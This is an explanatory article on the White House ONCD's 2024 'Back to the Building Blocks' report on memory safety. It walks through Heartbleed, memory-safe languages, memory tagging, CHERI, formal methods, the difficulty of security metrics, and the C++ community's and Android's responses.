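# "Back to the Building Blocks": the White House memory-safety report of 2024

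## What is memory safety, and why did the White House write about it?

*Back to the Building Blocks*, subtitled "A Path Toward Secure and Measurable Software", is a 19-page technical report by the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that advises the US president on cybersecurity. ONCD published it on 26 February 2024 under Harry Coker, then the National Cyber Director. Anjana Rajan, the assistant director for technology security, represented it publicly and described it in a White House press release as written "for engineers by engineers".

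ONCD asked software and hardware makers to eliminate a whole class of security flaws, called memory-safety vulnerabilities, chiefly by choosing programming languages that prevent them. It also asked researchers to find better ways to measure how secure software is. Neither request was legally binding. The case for changing languages depends on how programs use memory.

### Memory, and two ways to misuse it

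A running program keeps its data in memory, a long row of numbered bytes. One byte holds about one letter of English text, and its number is called its address. To store something, such as a photograph or a password, the program allocates a block of bytes. It finds the block again using a pointer, a variable that holds an address. When the program has finished with the block, it frees it so that other data can go there.

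Adjacent blocks of memory often hold unrelated data. For example, a visitor's message may sit directly in front of a secret key. Operating systems keep programs out of one another's memory, but inside a single program an ordinary processor does little to keep an access within the right block, so the software has to do it.

ONCD defines a memory-safety vulnerability as a flaw that lets a program access, write, allocate or free memory in unintended ways. It divides these flaws into spatial and temporal errors. A spatial error is an access outside the bounds of an object, such as reading the 600th byte of a 500-byte block. A temporal error is an access at the wrong time, typically after the program has freed the memory.

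Either can look harmless, since often the only symptom is a crash, but attackers look for crashes. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, described their method in *Software Memory Safety* (2023). An attacker feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs, a technique called fuzzing, until one crashes it. The attacker then studies the code around the crash to work out what a more carefully built input could do. In the worst case, it could take control of the machine.

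### Heartbleed, in numbers

The best-known spatial error of the past fifteen years is Heartbleed, which became public in 2014. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that a large share of the world's websites used for encrypted connections. OpenSSL had a feature called the heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message and the other sends it back, confirming to both that the connection is still active.

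A heartbeat request has four parts: one byte for the type of message, two bytes in which the sender gives the length of the payload, the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of padding. If the payload is the word "hello", the correct length is 5, and the request with minimum padding is 1 + 2 + 5 + 16 = 24 bytes.

An attacker could send the same 24 bytes but write 60,000 in the length field. The flawed server never compared that number with the size of the request, so it would copy 60,000 bytes into its reply, starting at the "h" of "hello". The first 5 would be the payload and the next 16 would be padding. The other 59,979 would be whatever came after the request in the server's memory, which could include passwords, other visitors' messages or the private key that protected the site's traffic. A two-byte length field can hold numbers up to 65,535, so one request could extract about 64 kilobytes.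 The attacker could send as many requests as they liked.

The repair took one line. Watson, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *CHERI-RISC-V*, a slide deck on safer processors, reproduce it:

`if (1+2+payload+16 > s->s3->rrec.length) return 0;`

Here `payload` is the claimed length and `rrec.length` is the actual size of the record received. For the attacker's request, the left side is 60,019 and the right side is 24, so the server drops the message.

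Relying on programmers to check is unreliable, because they would have to remember at every copy in millions of lines of code, and even a correct check can fail. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) gives an example from the company's Edge browser. The code correctly checked a position in a string, but another operation could change the string's size before the code used that position, causing the browser to write outside the string's bounds. Microsoft fixed the flaw by moving the check closer to the point of use, but its engineers warned that tidying the code later could easily bring the flaw back.

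Temporal errors are harder to spot in code. For example, a program might free the record of a user who has logged out but keep a pointer to it. The same memory may soon hold something else, such as a message from an attacker. If the program later follows the old pointer to check whether the user is an administrator, it takes the answer from the attacker's message. Programmers call this a use-after-free. Edge had one too. The browser took a pointer to a JavaScript object's buffer, then converted another value to a number. That conversion could run more of the web page's code, which could discard the buffer, but the browser still used the pointer afterward. Microsoft judged it nearly impossible to prove that such an error would never recur in a program as complex as a browser.

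### What languages can do about it

Both Edge flaws and Heartbleed were in C or C++ code. In these languages a pointer is little more than an address. It doesn't record how long its block is or whether the block still exists, and the programmer can add to it or subtract from it freely. In C the programmer must also free memory by hand. C++ offers safer tools: "spans", which store their own length, and "smart pointers", which track which part of the program is responsible for a block. But these are optional, and Microsoft's engineers found it difficult to make everyone use them.

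Much software is still written in these languages for good reasons. In Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019), Gavin Thomas, a security manager at the company, wrote that C++ is very fast, needs little memory, behaves predictably and runs almost anywhere. Operating systems, browsers and network equipment need all of these qualities.

Memory-safe languages prevent memory errors so that individual programmers don't have to. They do this with a few techniques, each of which has drawbacks.

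**Bounds checks** catch spatial errors. The language stores each array's length with the array and checks any access that might be out of bounds against it. A request to copy 60,000 bytes out of a 24-byte array then ends in an error instead of leaking data. The checks slow the program down. The NSA called this overhead considerable, but added that a careful C programmer who writes the same checks by hand can incur similar overhead.

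**Garbage collection** prevents use-after-free. In Java, C#, Go or Python, the programmer does not free memory. Instead, a part of the language's machinery called the garbage collector reclaims only blocks that the program can no longer reach through any pointer, so no pointer to a reclaimed block can exist. Consumer Reports, the US consumer organisation, noted in its *Memory Safety Convening Report* that garbage collection makes many parts of programming simpler and the languages easier to learn. But the collector uses memory and processor time, and it may run at moments the programmer did not choose. That can be unacceptable in the core of an operating system or the controller of a spacecraft.

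Rust, a language that originated at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, manages memory through **ownership rules**. Every piece of data has exactly one owner, and the program frees the data when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but no borrow may outlast the data, and while one part can change the data, no other part may hold a reference to it. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, checks these rules before the program runs and rejects any program that breaks them. For example, a program might keep a reference to the third item of a list and then add an item to the list. Adding the item may move the whole list to a larger space in memory, which would leave the reference pointing at the old location. A C++ compiler will accept this program, but Rust's compiler will reject it if the program uses the reference again afterwards.

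Rust therefore needs no garbage collector, though it still checks array bounds while the program runs. But it makes more work for the programmer. The NSA warned that just getting a program to compile in the strictest languages can take considerable work, and Consumer Reports found that Rust's reputation for difficulty may put people off learning it.

None of these languages is completely safe. Some tasks, such as talking directly to hardware, require operations that no compiler can verify as safe, so most memory-safe languages let programmers switch the protections off. In Rust, the programmer must mark that code `unsafe`. Programs in safe languages also often call older libraries written in C. The NSA thought that these exceptions weaken the guarantee, but that reviewers can at least see where to look.

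### Where the 70 percent comes from

ONCD wrote that industry analysis had in some cases traced "up to 70 percent of security vulnerabilities in memory unsafe languages" to memory safety issues. The figure covered vulnerabilities that had been patched and assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

ONCD's endnote for this points to Microsoft's 2019 post about safer languages, which is based on a talk that Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, gave at the BlueHat IL conference earlier that year. Miller had sorted the vulnerabilities that Microsoft patched between 2006 and 2018. Each year, about 70 percent were memory-safety flaws. The steadiness of that share is arguably more telling than its size, because Microsoft had worked on code review, training and automated analysis throughout those years.

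Other companies' figures are broadly similar but vary a fair amount. Google's analysis of Chromium, the open-source project behind its Chrome browser, also found about 70 percent. It covered 912 bugs of high or critical severity from 2015 to 2020, according to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo. Miller (2020) later compared other firms' figures with Microsoft's: roughly 60 percent of high-severity vulnerabilities in Chrome, 66 percent for iOS 12, 72 percent for macOS 10.14 and 90 percent for Android. The "up to" figure in ONCD's sentence is therefore not an upper limit for the industry.

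All of these are large bodies of code with a great deal of C and C++ in them, and the percentages apply only to flaws in that code, not to all software flaws. A company that writes its products in Java or Python would get a very different count. Memory-safe languages can still have serious flaws. ONCD's own report mentions Log4Shell, the 2021 vulnerability in a logging library for Java, a memory-safe language, which governments and companies around the world rushed to deal with. The 70 percent figure is also not a share of attacks, since attackers exploit only some of the flaws that makers patch. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reviewed the flaws behind recent real-world exploitation. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) lists memory-safety failures as one recurring group, alongside injection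 flaws (where a program runs hostile input as commands), poor input validation, path traversal and broken access control.

The 70 percent figure measures how large the problem is in unsafe code, but ONCD offered it as evidence that moving to memory-safe languages has a "demonstrably positive effect". Testing whether a change of language removes the problem requires before-and-after data, and for that ONCD pointed to Google's experience with Android.

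### How the report came about

For the public, ONCD relied less on percentages than on famous cases. Rajan named five in the White House press release and gave memory-safety vulnerabilities as their common root cause:

- the Morris worm of 1988, one of the first to spread across the internet, which got into some machines through a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block);
- the Slammer worm of 2003, which used an overflow in Microsoft's database software and clogged networks worldwide;
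- Heartbleed in 2014;
- Trident in 2016, a chain of iPhone flaws that served to install spyware;
- Blastpass in 2023, another iPhone chain, which needed no tap or click from the victim.

The report itself has the same list without Trident.

Earlier action elsewhere in government partly explains why the White House did not address this long-standing problem until 2024. On 10 November 2022, the NSA (2022) released the original version of its memory-safety guidance, which advised organisations to move from C and C++ to memory-safe languages where possible. The House and Senate committees also included language in the appropriations legislation for fiscal year 2023 that required ONCD to brief them on the subject.

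The larger push came from the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. In *The Biden-Harris Administration Releases New National Cybersecurity Strategy*, Lostri and Pell (2023) describe its two central shifts as moving responsibility for security from end users and small organisations to those best placed to carry it, and changing incentives to favour long-term investment. Memory safety suits this programme well because the owner of a phone can install a patch but cannot change how the maker's programmers handle pointers. The strategy also proposed legal liability for makers who fail to take reasonable precautions, which Lostri and Pell thought might be its most controversial element. Liability needed an act of Congress, but the White House could publish a technical report addressed to engineers without one.

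ONCD then issued a request for public comment in 2023. Its title in the White House archive mentions both open-source software security and memory-safe programming languages. ExecutiveGov's *ONCD Unveils 2023 Year End Report on Open Source Software Security Initiative* describes the request as part of that wider initiative. ONCD also drew on a series of technical workshops around the country about the cybersecurity of space systems, according to the White House's *ONCD Rallies Industry, Academia, and Civil Society to Join Effort* (2024). The finished report has several paragraphs on spacecraft, as the hard case where a memory-safe language may not yet be practical. In December 2023, before the report came out, CISA, the NSA and partner agencies abroad also published guidance on how manufacturers could plan the change to memory-safe languages.

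The report took more than a year, a senior administration official told reporters on a call, according to The Record's *After decades of memory-related software bugs, White House calls on industry*. The official hoped memory safety would be on the agenda at companies' next board meetings, and warned that for some the move to memory safety could become "a multi-decade effort".

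## What does the report recommend, and how would each remedy work?

ONCD called the choice of programming language the "highest leverage method" for reducing memory-safety vulnerabilities. It treated memory-safe chips and formal methods as complements to this, for places where changing language is impractical and for flaws that remain after a change.

### Languages, for new code and old

For new products, the report advises makers to choose a memory-safe language at the design stage, before there is code to rewrite. ONCD noted that dozens of such languages exist and did not tell makers which to use.

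Existing code is harder to make memory safe. ONCD suggested a hybrid approach, in which developers identify the riskiest functions or libraries, rewrite those first and leave the rest in the old language. An endnote gives criteria from Prossimo, a project that rewrites critical open-source components in Rust. The best candidates are very widely used, sit on a network boundary, perform a critical function and are written in a language that is not memory safe. OpenSSL at the time of Heartbleed would have met all four criteria, while an in-house C++ program for drawing floor plans would probably meet only the last.

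ONCD accepted that a memory-safe language may not be feasible "in some distinct situations". It gave no general test for recognising these situations, but worked through a single example, spacecraft.

### The spacecraft exception

ONCD listed three requirements for a language used in space systems. The language must let code run close to the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that the code can interact tightly with the hardware. The code's timing must be predictable. And the language must either have no garbage collector or let the programmer override the one it has, because a garbage collector can interrupt a program and make its timing unpredictable.

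ONCD described C and C++ as the most widely used languages with all three properties. Rust has them too, but ONCD noted that it "has not yet been proven in space systems". ONCD wanted better development tools, more trained programmers and case studies from systems in use before it would call memory-safe languages viable for space systems.

In *Bringing Rust to Safety-Critical Systems in Space* (2024), Seidel and Beier found open-source satellite software that used Rust but little adoption by industry. One obstacle is that safety-critical projects may need a qualified compiler, which is one that has passed testing against an industry safety standard. Ferrous Systems had qualified a Rust compiler for cars and industrial equipment, but qualification for aerospace was only planned.

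Seidel and Beier also tried the hybrid approach on a small scale. They took the Cubesat Space Protocol, a popular C library for communicating with small satellites, and replaced some of its functions with Rust versions. Programs that use the library did not have to change. In the process, they found and fixed three previously unreported vulnerabilities. Such flaws matter more on satellites than on desktop computers, because embedded systems mostly lack the standard defences that make memory errors hard to exploit, and nobody can physically reset a satellite in orbit.

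ONCD did not mention Ada, a language with a long history in aerospace. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study of how the US military could get better software, classifies SPARK, a subset of Ada, as memory-safe. British air traffic controllers have relied on a SPARK system since 2011. This suggests that space systems had options beyond C, C++ and an unproven Rust, although air traffic control is not spaceflight.

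### Memory tagging

Where the language has to stay, the chip can do some of the checking. ONCD gave two examples, which work quite differently.

The first is the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), which the chip designer Arm published in 2019. When a program allocates a block of memory, the allocator (the code that hands out memory) picks a small number called a tag. The hardware stores the tag with each 16-byte piece of the block, and the allocator puts a copy in spare bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two tags at every access. If they differ, it raises an error and the operating system can stop the program.

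Suppose the 24-byte Heartbleed request sits in a block of its own. The block takes up two 16-byte pieces, or 32 bytes, both with tag 5, and the next block has tag 9. The server starts copying at the "h" of "hello", the fourth byte. It can read 8 bytes past the end of the request without detection, because those bytes belong to the second piece. At the 33rd byte from the start of the block, the pointer's tag of 5 doesn't match the memory's tag of 9, so the copy fails long before it reaches 60,000 bytes.

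Tags also catch use-after-free errors. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains that the allocator gives memory a new tag when reusing it, so an old pointer's tag no longer matches.

This protection is probabilistic because Arm's tags are only four bits long, which allows 16 values. An allocator can give neighbouring blocks different tags, which reliably stops an overflow from one block into the next. But some flaws let an attacker jump to a distant block. If the allocator chose the tags at random, the attacker has a 1 in 16 chance of a match. A stale pointer can also become valid again if the allocator gives the block its old tag after several reuses. A wrong guess normally crashes the program, which may alert the defenders, but a service that restarts automatically gives the attacker another try.

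An attacker who can learn the tags doesn't have to guess them. Modern processors execute some instructions early, based on a prediction, and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work can leave measurable traces. Apple cites research showing that attackers could use such traces to get around MTE on Google's Pixel phones. ONCD had called tagging effective for detecting memory bugs but warned against treating it as a comprehensive defence.

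Apple judged the original MTE too weak to stop attacks as they happen and worked with Arm on an enhanced version, which Arm released in 2022. The original had an optional mode that reports errors late, which gives attackers time to act. It also did not check accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. Apple's system checks immediately, makes it much harder to reach untagged memory from a tagged block, and includes defences against tag leaks. Apple's own attack team tried to adapt exploit chains from earlier real-world spyware attacks to the system and could not get any of them working again. This is strong evidence about known attacks, although it comes from Apple itself. Apple concedes that the system misses some errors, such as an overflow between two parts of the same block.

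### CHERI

The second example is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began developing in 2010. It replaces the ordinary pointer with a "capability". *CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. On a 64-bit machine, a capability takes 128 bits. Half holds the address, and the other half holds the compressed bounds of the memory block and permissions, such as whether the program may write there. A separate bit, which ordinary instructions cannot set, records whether the capability is genuine.

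In the Heartbleed case, the allocator would give the server a capability whose bounds cover exactly 24 bytes. The server would move the capability's address to the "h" of "hello" and begin to copy, and the processor would check each access against the bounds. The first 21 bytes, which are the payload and its padding, would pass, and the 22nd would fail.

An attacker can't get around this by editing the capability. A program can narrow the bounds but never widen them, and if anything overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor sets the extra bit to zero and will not use the capability. The protection doesn't depend on a secret that an attacker could guess or that could leak. Engineers call it deterministic because the same out-of-bounds access fails every time.

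Bounds do not help with use-after-free, because a stale capability still has valid bounds. CHERI systems handle this by quarantining freed memory, which the program cannot reuse until a periodic sweep of memory has cancelled any capabilities that still point to it. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that sweeping takes time, that quarantine ties up memory, and that the method does not suit the stack, where functions keep their short-lived variables.

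CHERI's main drawback is that it needs new processors and recompiled software, though the changes to the software itself can be small. Watson and colleagues report that in a 2021 trial, developers adapted about six million lines of desktop software in three staff-months, changing 0.026 percent of them, or roughly 1,600 lines. The kernel of the FreeBSD operating system needed changes to far more of its code, 1.4 percent. On a tuned version of Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor, the lowest measured slowdown for a set of standard test programs was 5.7 percent, with bounds protection only. The team estimated that a mature design would reduce this to 2 to 3 percent. Microsoft reviewed its critical vulnerabilities from 2019 and found that full CHERI protection would have reliably stopped more than two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws among them.

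### Which of these chips people can buy

Tagging is much further along in deployment. In September 2025 Apple introduced the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, which have tagging always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. According to Apple, Google had offered MTE on Android only to at-risk users who opted in. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple’s new memory protection?* (2025) notes that GrapheneOS, an alternative operating system popular on Pixel phones, was already using similar protection.

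Most PCs and servers have x86 processors from Intel or AMD, which are further behind. The two companies are writing a joint memory-tagging specification called ChkTag, which Evangelista announced in *ChkTag* on Intel's site. The announcement gave no date for any processor (OSNews, *Intel, AMD to bring memory tagging to x86 at some point*). In 2026 Intel was still adapting Linux for future chips with the feature, according to Phoronix's *Intel Adapting Linux's LAM In Preparing For ChkTag*.

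CHERI is only now moving from research into commercial chips, later than its developers expected. In 2024 Watson and colleagues wrote that SCI Semiconductor, a British company, expected to ship chips late that year. The chips use CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small embedded devices that began at Microsoft. In March 2026 a post by a company co-founder, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), showed a chip from one of the first batch. It runs at up to 250 MHz, which is fast enough for a sensor or an industrial controller but not for a phone. The company raised £5 million in September 2026 to scale up production, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (2026). CHERIoT (2025) reported that RISC-V International, which maintains an open processor standard, was working on a common CHERI base. That could make it easier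 for other chip makers to adopt CHERI.

### Proof instead of testing

Memory-safe languages and chips do not prevent flaws unrelated to memory safety, so ONCD also recommended formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software or hardware has a stated property.

The Heartbleed repair makes a small example. Let *n* be the true length of the record and *p* the payload length that the sender claims. The property to prove is that the server never reads past the end of the record. The repaired code continues only if

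1 + 2 + *p* + 16 ≤ *n*, or *p* + 19 ≤ *n*.

It then copies *p* bytes, starting after the first three, so the copy ends at byte *p* + 3. Since *p* + 3 is less than *p* + 19, which is at most *n*, the copy always ends inside the record.

Those few lines cover every possible request. Exhaustive testing would mean trying 65,536 values of *p* for each record length, and the original, flawed code would have passed every test in which the sender gave the correct length. A proof tool also has to account for how the machine does arithmetic. Suppose the program had stored the sum in a 16-bit variable, which can't hold a number above 65,535. A claim of 65,535 gives a sum of 65,554, which would wrap round to 18. Because 18 is less than 24, the attacker's request would pass the check. The proof would then fail, revealing an error that a person reading the code could easily miss.

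ONCD described three techniques. **Sound static analysis** examines a program without running it. "Sound" means that if the tool reports no violation of a property, there is none. The tradeoff is false alarms about correct code. On the unrepaired heartbeat code, such a tool would flag the copy because *p* can be as large as 65,535 while the record may be much shorter. **Model checking** explores every state that a system, or a simplified model of it, can reach. It can check broader properties, such as whether a user who has logged out can ever end up with administrator rights. But the number of states grows very quickly, and 30 independent on/off settings give more than a billion combinations. ONCD acknowledged that this limits the technique at scale.

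**Assertion-based testing** writes the property into the code as a statement that the program checks as it runs, for example that *p* + 19 never exceeds *n* when copying. The program then reports a fault close to where it occurs. On its own, this is weaker than the other two because it checks only the runs that happen. A tool can also prove that the assertion holds for all inputs, which is how SPARK works.

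ONCD saw two ways for ordinary developers to benefit. The first is to build proof into their tools, so that the compiler verifies a security condition whenever they compile the program. The British air traffic system is a large example. The National Academies report that it has 250,000 lines of SPARK, and that the tools could prove more than 150,000 conditions automatically in about three hours.

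The second is to use components that someone else has verified. ONCD cited Project Everest, in which Microsoft and academic researchers produced verified cryptographic code. Firefox and the Linux kernel now use that code, and their developers didn't have to learn how to write proofs. There is good evidence that verified components have fewer bugs. The National Academies describe an experiment in which researchers fed randomly generated programs to several C compilers. They found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers but only a handful in CompCert, which is largely verified, and those were all in an unverified part.

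The obstacle has been the amount of work required. The first release of seL4, a verified operating-system core, had 10,000 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. Verification has therefore mostly been limited to small, critical and heavily used components, and experts, many of them with doctorates, have done most of the work. A proof also covers only what its specification covers. If the specification leaves out timing, for example, a verified program can still leak a secret key through its response times.

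AI could reduce the work of writing proofs. ONCD's endnotes cite early research on using language models to write formal statements and verifiable code. By 2025 the National Academies counted AI-based methods among the reasons that proof automation had improved, and urged investment in models that help programmers construct proofs. The task suits AI because a small checking program can verify a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. The academies thought proofs still needed a good deal of human ingenuity, but that is probably the part of their assessment that will become outdated first. They also hoped that AI would translate written requirements into formal specifications, but if the translation doesn't match what people want, the checker will still accept a proof of the wrong property.

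### Measuring security

ONCD's other request was for a reliable metric of software security, to address a market failure. Customers don't demand more secure software because they can't tell which software is more secure, so makers have too little reason to invest in security. A reliable metric would let customers compare products and give makers more reason to improve them.

ONCD considered counts of known vulnerabilities insufficient as a measure of security, though it did ask software makers to publish timely and complete CVE data, including the type of weakness behind each flaw. The counts depend on how hard people have looked, so a library with 40 CVEs may just have had more diligent reviewers than a library with none. Past flaws also don't necessarily predict future ones.

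ONCD drew its account of the deeper difficulties from a 2016 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. Software has no uniform structure, so what counts as good security depends on the program and its use. Complex software does not always behave predictably, and its failures may not follow the neat probability distributions that engineers use elsewhere. Analysts can assess only what they can quantify, while attackers keep changing their methods. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, adds that nobody knows in advance all the properties a secure system must have. It compares the unknown properties to black swans, because people who have seen only white swans may believe that all swans are white until a black one turns up.

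Nobody knows how to produce a good metric, but ONCD described what one would make possible. Organisations could track a product's score continuously, plot it on a graph and calculate how fast it changes. If the score improved quickly after a new vulnerability was discovered, that would be a sign of a trustworthy vendor.

The sketch also includes roles for executives. A manufacturer's chief technology officer could use the metric to decide how to hire, organise and test. A customer's chief information officer could use it to choose between products. The chief information security officer, who often has to protect software that someone else chose, could use it to decide which programs to run in a restricted environment. ONCD wanted chief executives and boards to be ultimately accountable.

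Paul Black, a NIST computer scientist, co-wrote both 2016 NIST publications that ONCD relied on for this part. He reviewed the report for an engineering magazine in *Reliability in Building Blocks for Secure Software* (Black, 2024). The review summarizes the report's case that the technical community can greatly improve cybersecurity through memory-safe languages, memory-safe hardware and formal methods, and also covers the roles of executives. Black was blunter about metrics in *Software Metrics* (Black, 2025), calling them "theoretically impossible", but he argued that some things in the life of a piece of software can be measured and that measuring them would bring tremendous benefit.

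No general security metric of the kind ONCD wanted seems to have come into use since the report. Tempero and Ralph (2026), in *Making Software Metrics Useful*, found that even ordinary software metrics rarely inform decisions about building software, such as whether a set of tests is sufficient. They argue that this is because the people who developed the metrics didn't understand the science of measurement.

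The lack of a metric has also held back the other remedies. According to the National Academies, formal methods struggled to reach the mainstream partly because advocates could not quantify the added assurance to weigh it against the extra cost. Some teams got around this by pointing to benefits that companies can measure. Amazon, for example, replaced the program that controls access to its cloud customers' data with a formally verified version that answered requests three times faster.

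A more modest option is to standardise one property, memory safety, instead of scoring security as a whole. *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* argues that standards are an essential step towards strong memory safety across government and industry. A buyer could then ask whether a product meets the standard, which is much easier to answer than how secure it is.

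## Who endorsed the report, who objected, and what does the evidence show?

When ONCD published the report, the White House released statements of support from seven companies and four people outside industry. Most of them praised the report without promising to do anything.

Fidelma Russo, chief technology officer of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), made the clearest commitment, writing that memory-safe computing would be "a new internal standard" for cloud-native development. This is probably easier than changing HPE's other software, since cloud software is often already written in memory-safe languages such as Go or Java. Russo gave no date and did not mention the firmware in HPE's servers. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a data-analysis company, said the company was committed to helping put the recommendations into practice but did not say how.

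The other companies were vaguer or had something to sell. Juergen Mueller of SAP, the business-software maker, called memory-safe languages an opportunity. Jason Urso of Honeywell called memory-safe programming a valuable addition to the defences of industrial networks. John Delmare of Accenture wanted companies to rewrite old code as well as choose safe languages for new applications, work that Accenture, a consulting firm, could do for them. Dan Guido of Trail of Bits, a security firm, backed safe languages and formal methods and offered his company's experience with them. Mark Dankberg of the satellite operator Viasat welcomed ONCD's outreach to the space community but didn't mention programming languages. Microsoft, Google and Apple, whose products supplied much of the evidence about memory safety, were not on the list.

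Outside industry, Jeff Moss, who runs the DEF CON and Black Hat hacker conferences, endorsed memory-safe languages as a way to end flaws that the industry had been patching for thirty years. Katie Gray of In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups for US intelligence agencies, wanted young companies to use these languages from the beginning. Sadie Creese, a computer scientist at Oxford, argued that removing preventable flaws would free security teams to deal with subtler attacks.

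Dan Boneh, a computer scientist at Stanford, was supportive but more reserved. He wrote that software would be much better if someone could wave a magic wand and translate all of it into a memory-safe language, but that no such wand existed yet. He also called preventing memory errors "only the beginning of a long journey". Critics of the memory-safety campaign have emphasized both points, and some of them also dispute that programmers need to stop using C++.

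### Making C++ safe instead

Bjarne Stroustrup, who designed C++, had objected to the NSA's guidance before ONCD wrote its report. In *A call to action* (2022), he complained that the NSA had lumped C and C++ together and ignored more than thirty years of progress. He argued that a good static analyser could guarantee the safety of C++ code at a fraction of the cost of switching languages. He added that billions of lines of C++ would not disappear, and that programs in safe languages would still have to call that code.

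Bjarne Stroustrup, the creator of C++, replied to ONCD in March 2024 in comments to InfoWorld, which Slashdot's *C++ Creator Rebuts White House Warning* reproduces. He was surprised that the government's writers seemed "oblivious of the strengths of contemporary C++". He pointed out that much good C++ uses smart pointers and similar tools instead of managing memory by hand.

But Stroustrup also conceded that few of the billions of lines of C++ completely follow modern guidelines, which is the main weakness in his case. A safe style helps only where people follow it, and Microsoft's engineers had found that getting everyone to do so is hard. Rust's compiler, by contrast, enforces its rules unless the programmer opts out.

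Stroustrup proposes "profiles" as a remedy. Davidson (2026), in *Profiles are coming*, describes a profile as a set of rules that tools can enforce to achieve a specific guarantee. The programmer requests it in the source code. For example, a bounds profile could forbid pointer arithmetic and require spans instead, and the compiler would reject code that breaks the rule. A company could adopt one profile at a time, which suits a large old codebase better than switching languages.

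Profiles have moved slowly. In February 2025, WG21, the international committee for C++, was preparing C++26, the next version of the standard. Many members considered the problem critical but the profiles not ready, according to WG21 (2025). The committee chose instead to pursue a white paper, a lighter document that lets compiler makers try a feature early. Safe C++, a rival proposal to add Rust-style ownership checks to the language, also missed C++26, according to Whole Tomato, a maker of C++ tools.

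C++26 does include two improvements that apply when a company recompiles its existing code, as Herb Sutter, a former chair of the committee, explains in *C++26 is done!* (2026):

- Reading a local variable before the program has stored anything in it is no longer "undefined behaviour", the term for cases where the standard places no limits on what the program may do. Such a read could previously expose leftover data or lead the compiler to produce dangerous code.
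- A hardened standard library checks bounds for dozens of its most common operations.

These changes could prevent many flaws, but they don't make C++ memory-safe. The library's checks don't cover access through a raw pointer, which OpenSSL used in Heartbleed, and they don't stop use-after-free in general. C++26 also adds "contracts", which InfoQ's *C++26* (2026) describes as conditions that must hold before and after a function runs, plus a new assertion statement. Contracts resemble the assertions that ONCD recommended, but programmers have to write them.

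Contracts then delayed the standard. National bodies sent C++26 back with comments, mostly about that feature, and the committee finished its technical work for a second time on 21 November 2026. Sutter (2026) reports in *C++26 is done (again)!* that another approval ballot was planned. Work on profiles is now aimed at C++29. In *Trip report* (2026), Sutter writes that the committee's safety group decided in June to write a specification for them, and describes a plan to go through the standard's undefined behaviour line by line. Stroustrup may yet get his guarantees, but a company choosing a language in 2026 cannot rely on them.

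Another option is to keep the C++ code and change the compiler. *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) describes Fil-C, a C and C++ compiler whose compiled programs stop when they access memory out of bounds or after freeing it. Fil-C tracks the memory each pointer may reach, much as CHERI does in hardware, and adds a garbage collector. Fil-C avoids a rewrite, but the garbage collector is a serious drawback for much of the software that still needs C or C++.

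### The cost of rewriting

Replacing billions of lines of working code would be very expensive, and a rewrite can introduce new flaws. Google argues that companies can leave most old code alone, because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. As code ages, people find and fix its flaws.

Google (2024) models the number of flaws left in code as exponential decay. If the average flaw survives for λ years, the share that remains after *t* years is e^(−*t*/λ). Google uses an average of 2.5 years, close to what it has seen in its own projects. After five years, e^(−5/2.5) ≈ 0.135 of the flaws remain, a 7.4-fold reduction. With lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software, the reduction is only 3.4-fold.

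Suppose a company has written a million lines of C++ every year for 20 years, and each new million contains 1,000 memory-safety flaws. With Google's average, about a third of the remaining flaws disappear each year. The newest code has 1,000, last year's has 670, the year before's has 449, and so on, for a total of about 3,030. The company now changes the language of its new code and rewrites nothing:

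| Years after the change | All new code in C++ | Half in a safe language | All in a safe language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3,030 | 3,030 | 3,030 |
| 1 | 3,030 | 2,530 | 2,030 |
| 3 | 3,030 | 1,970 | 910 |
| 5 | 3,030 | 1,720 | 410 |

(For simplicity, the safe language adds no memory-safety flaws.)

If the company instead rewrote all its code at least five years old and kept writing new code in C++, it would redo three-quarters of its code to remove about 410 flaws, and the C++ code it wrote the next year would add 1,000.

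The calculation depends on flaws continuing to disappear at the same rate. At the slower rate, 29 percent would remain after five years, instead of 14 percent. Researchers can also measure the lifetimes of known flaws only, so if old code holds many flaws that nobody has looked for, it is less safe than the model implies. AI tools now make such searches much easier for both attackers and defenders, so decay rates from before 2024 may not be a good guide to the next few years.

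### What happened on Android

Android's developers began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities that year, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google had counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76 percent of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, although most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. In November 2025, Vander Stoep (2025) reported for Google in *Rust in Android* that the year's share was below 20 percent for the first time.

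The number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell by more than 80 percent between 2019 and 2024. Their share of all vulnerabilities also fell, but this seems to be partly because other kinds of flaws became more common. Google's numbers imply roughly 70 other vulnerabilities in 2019 and about 114 in 2024, possibly because Android grew or people searched harder. That increase would lower the share of memory-safety flaws, but it cannot explain the drop in their number.

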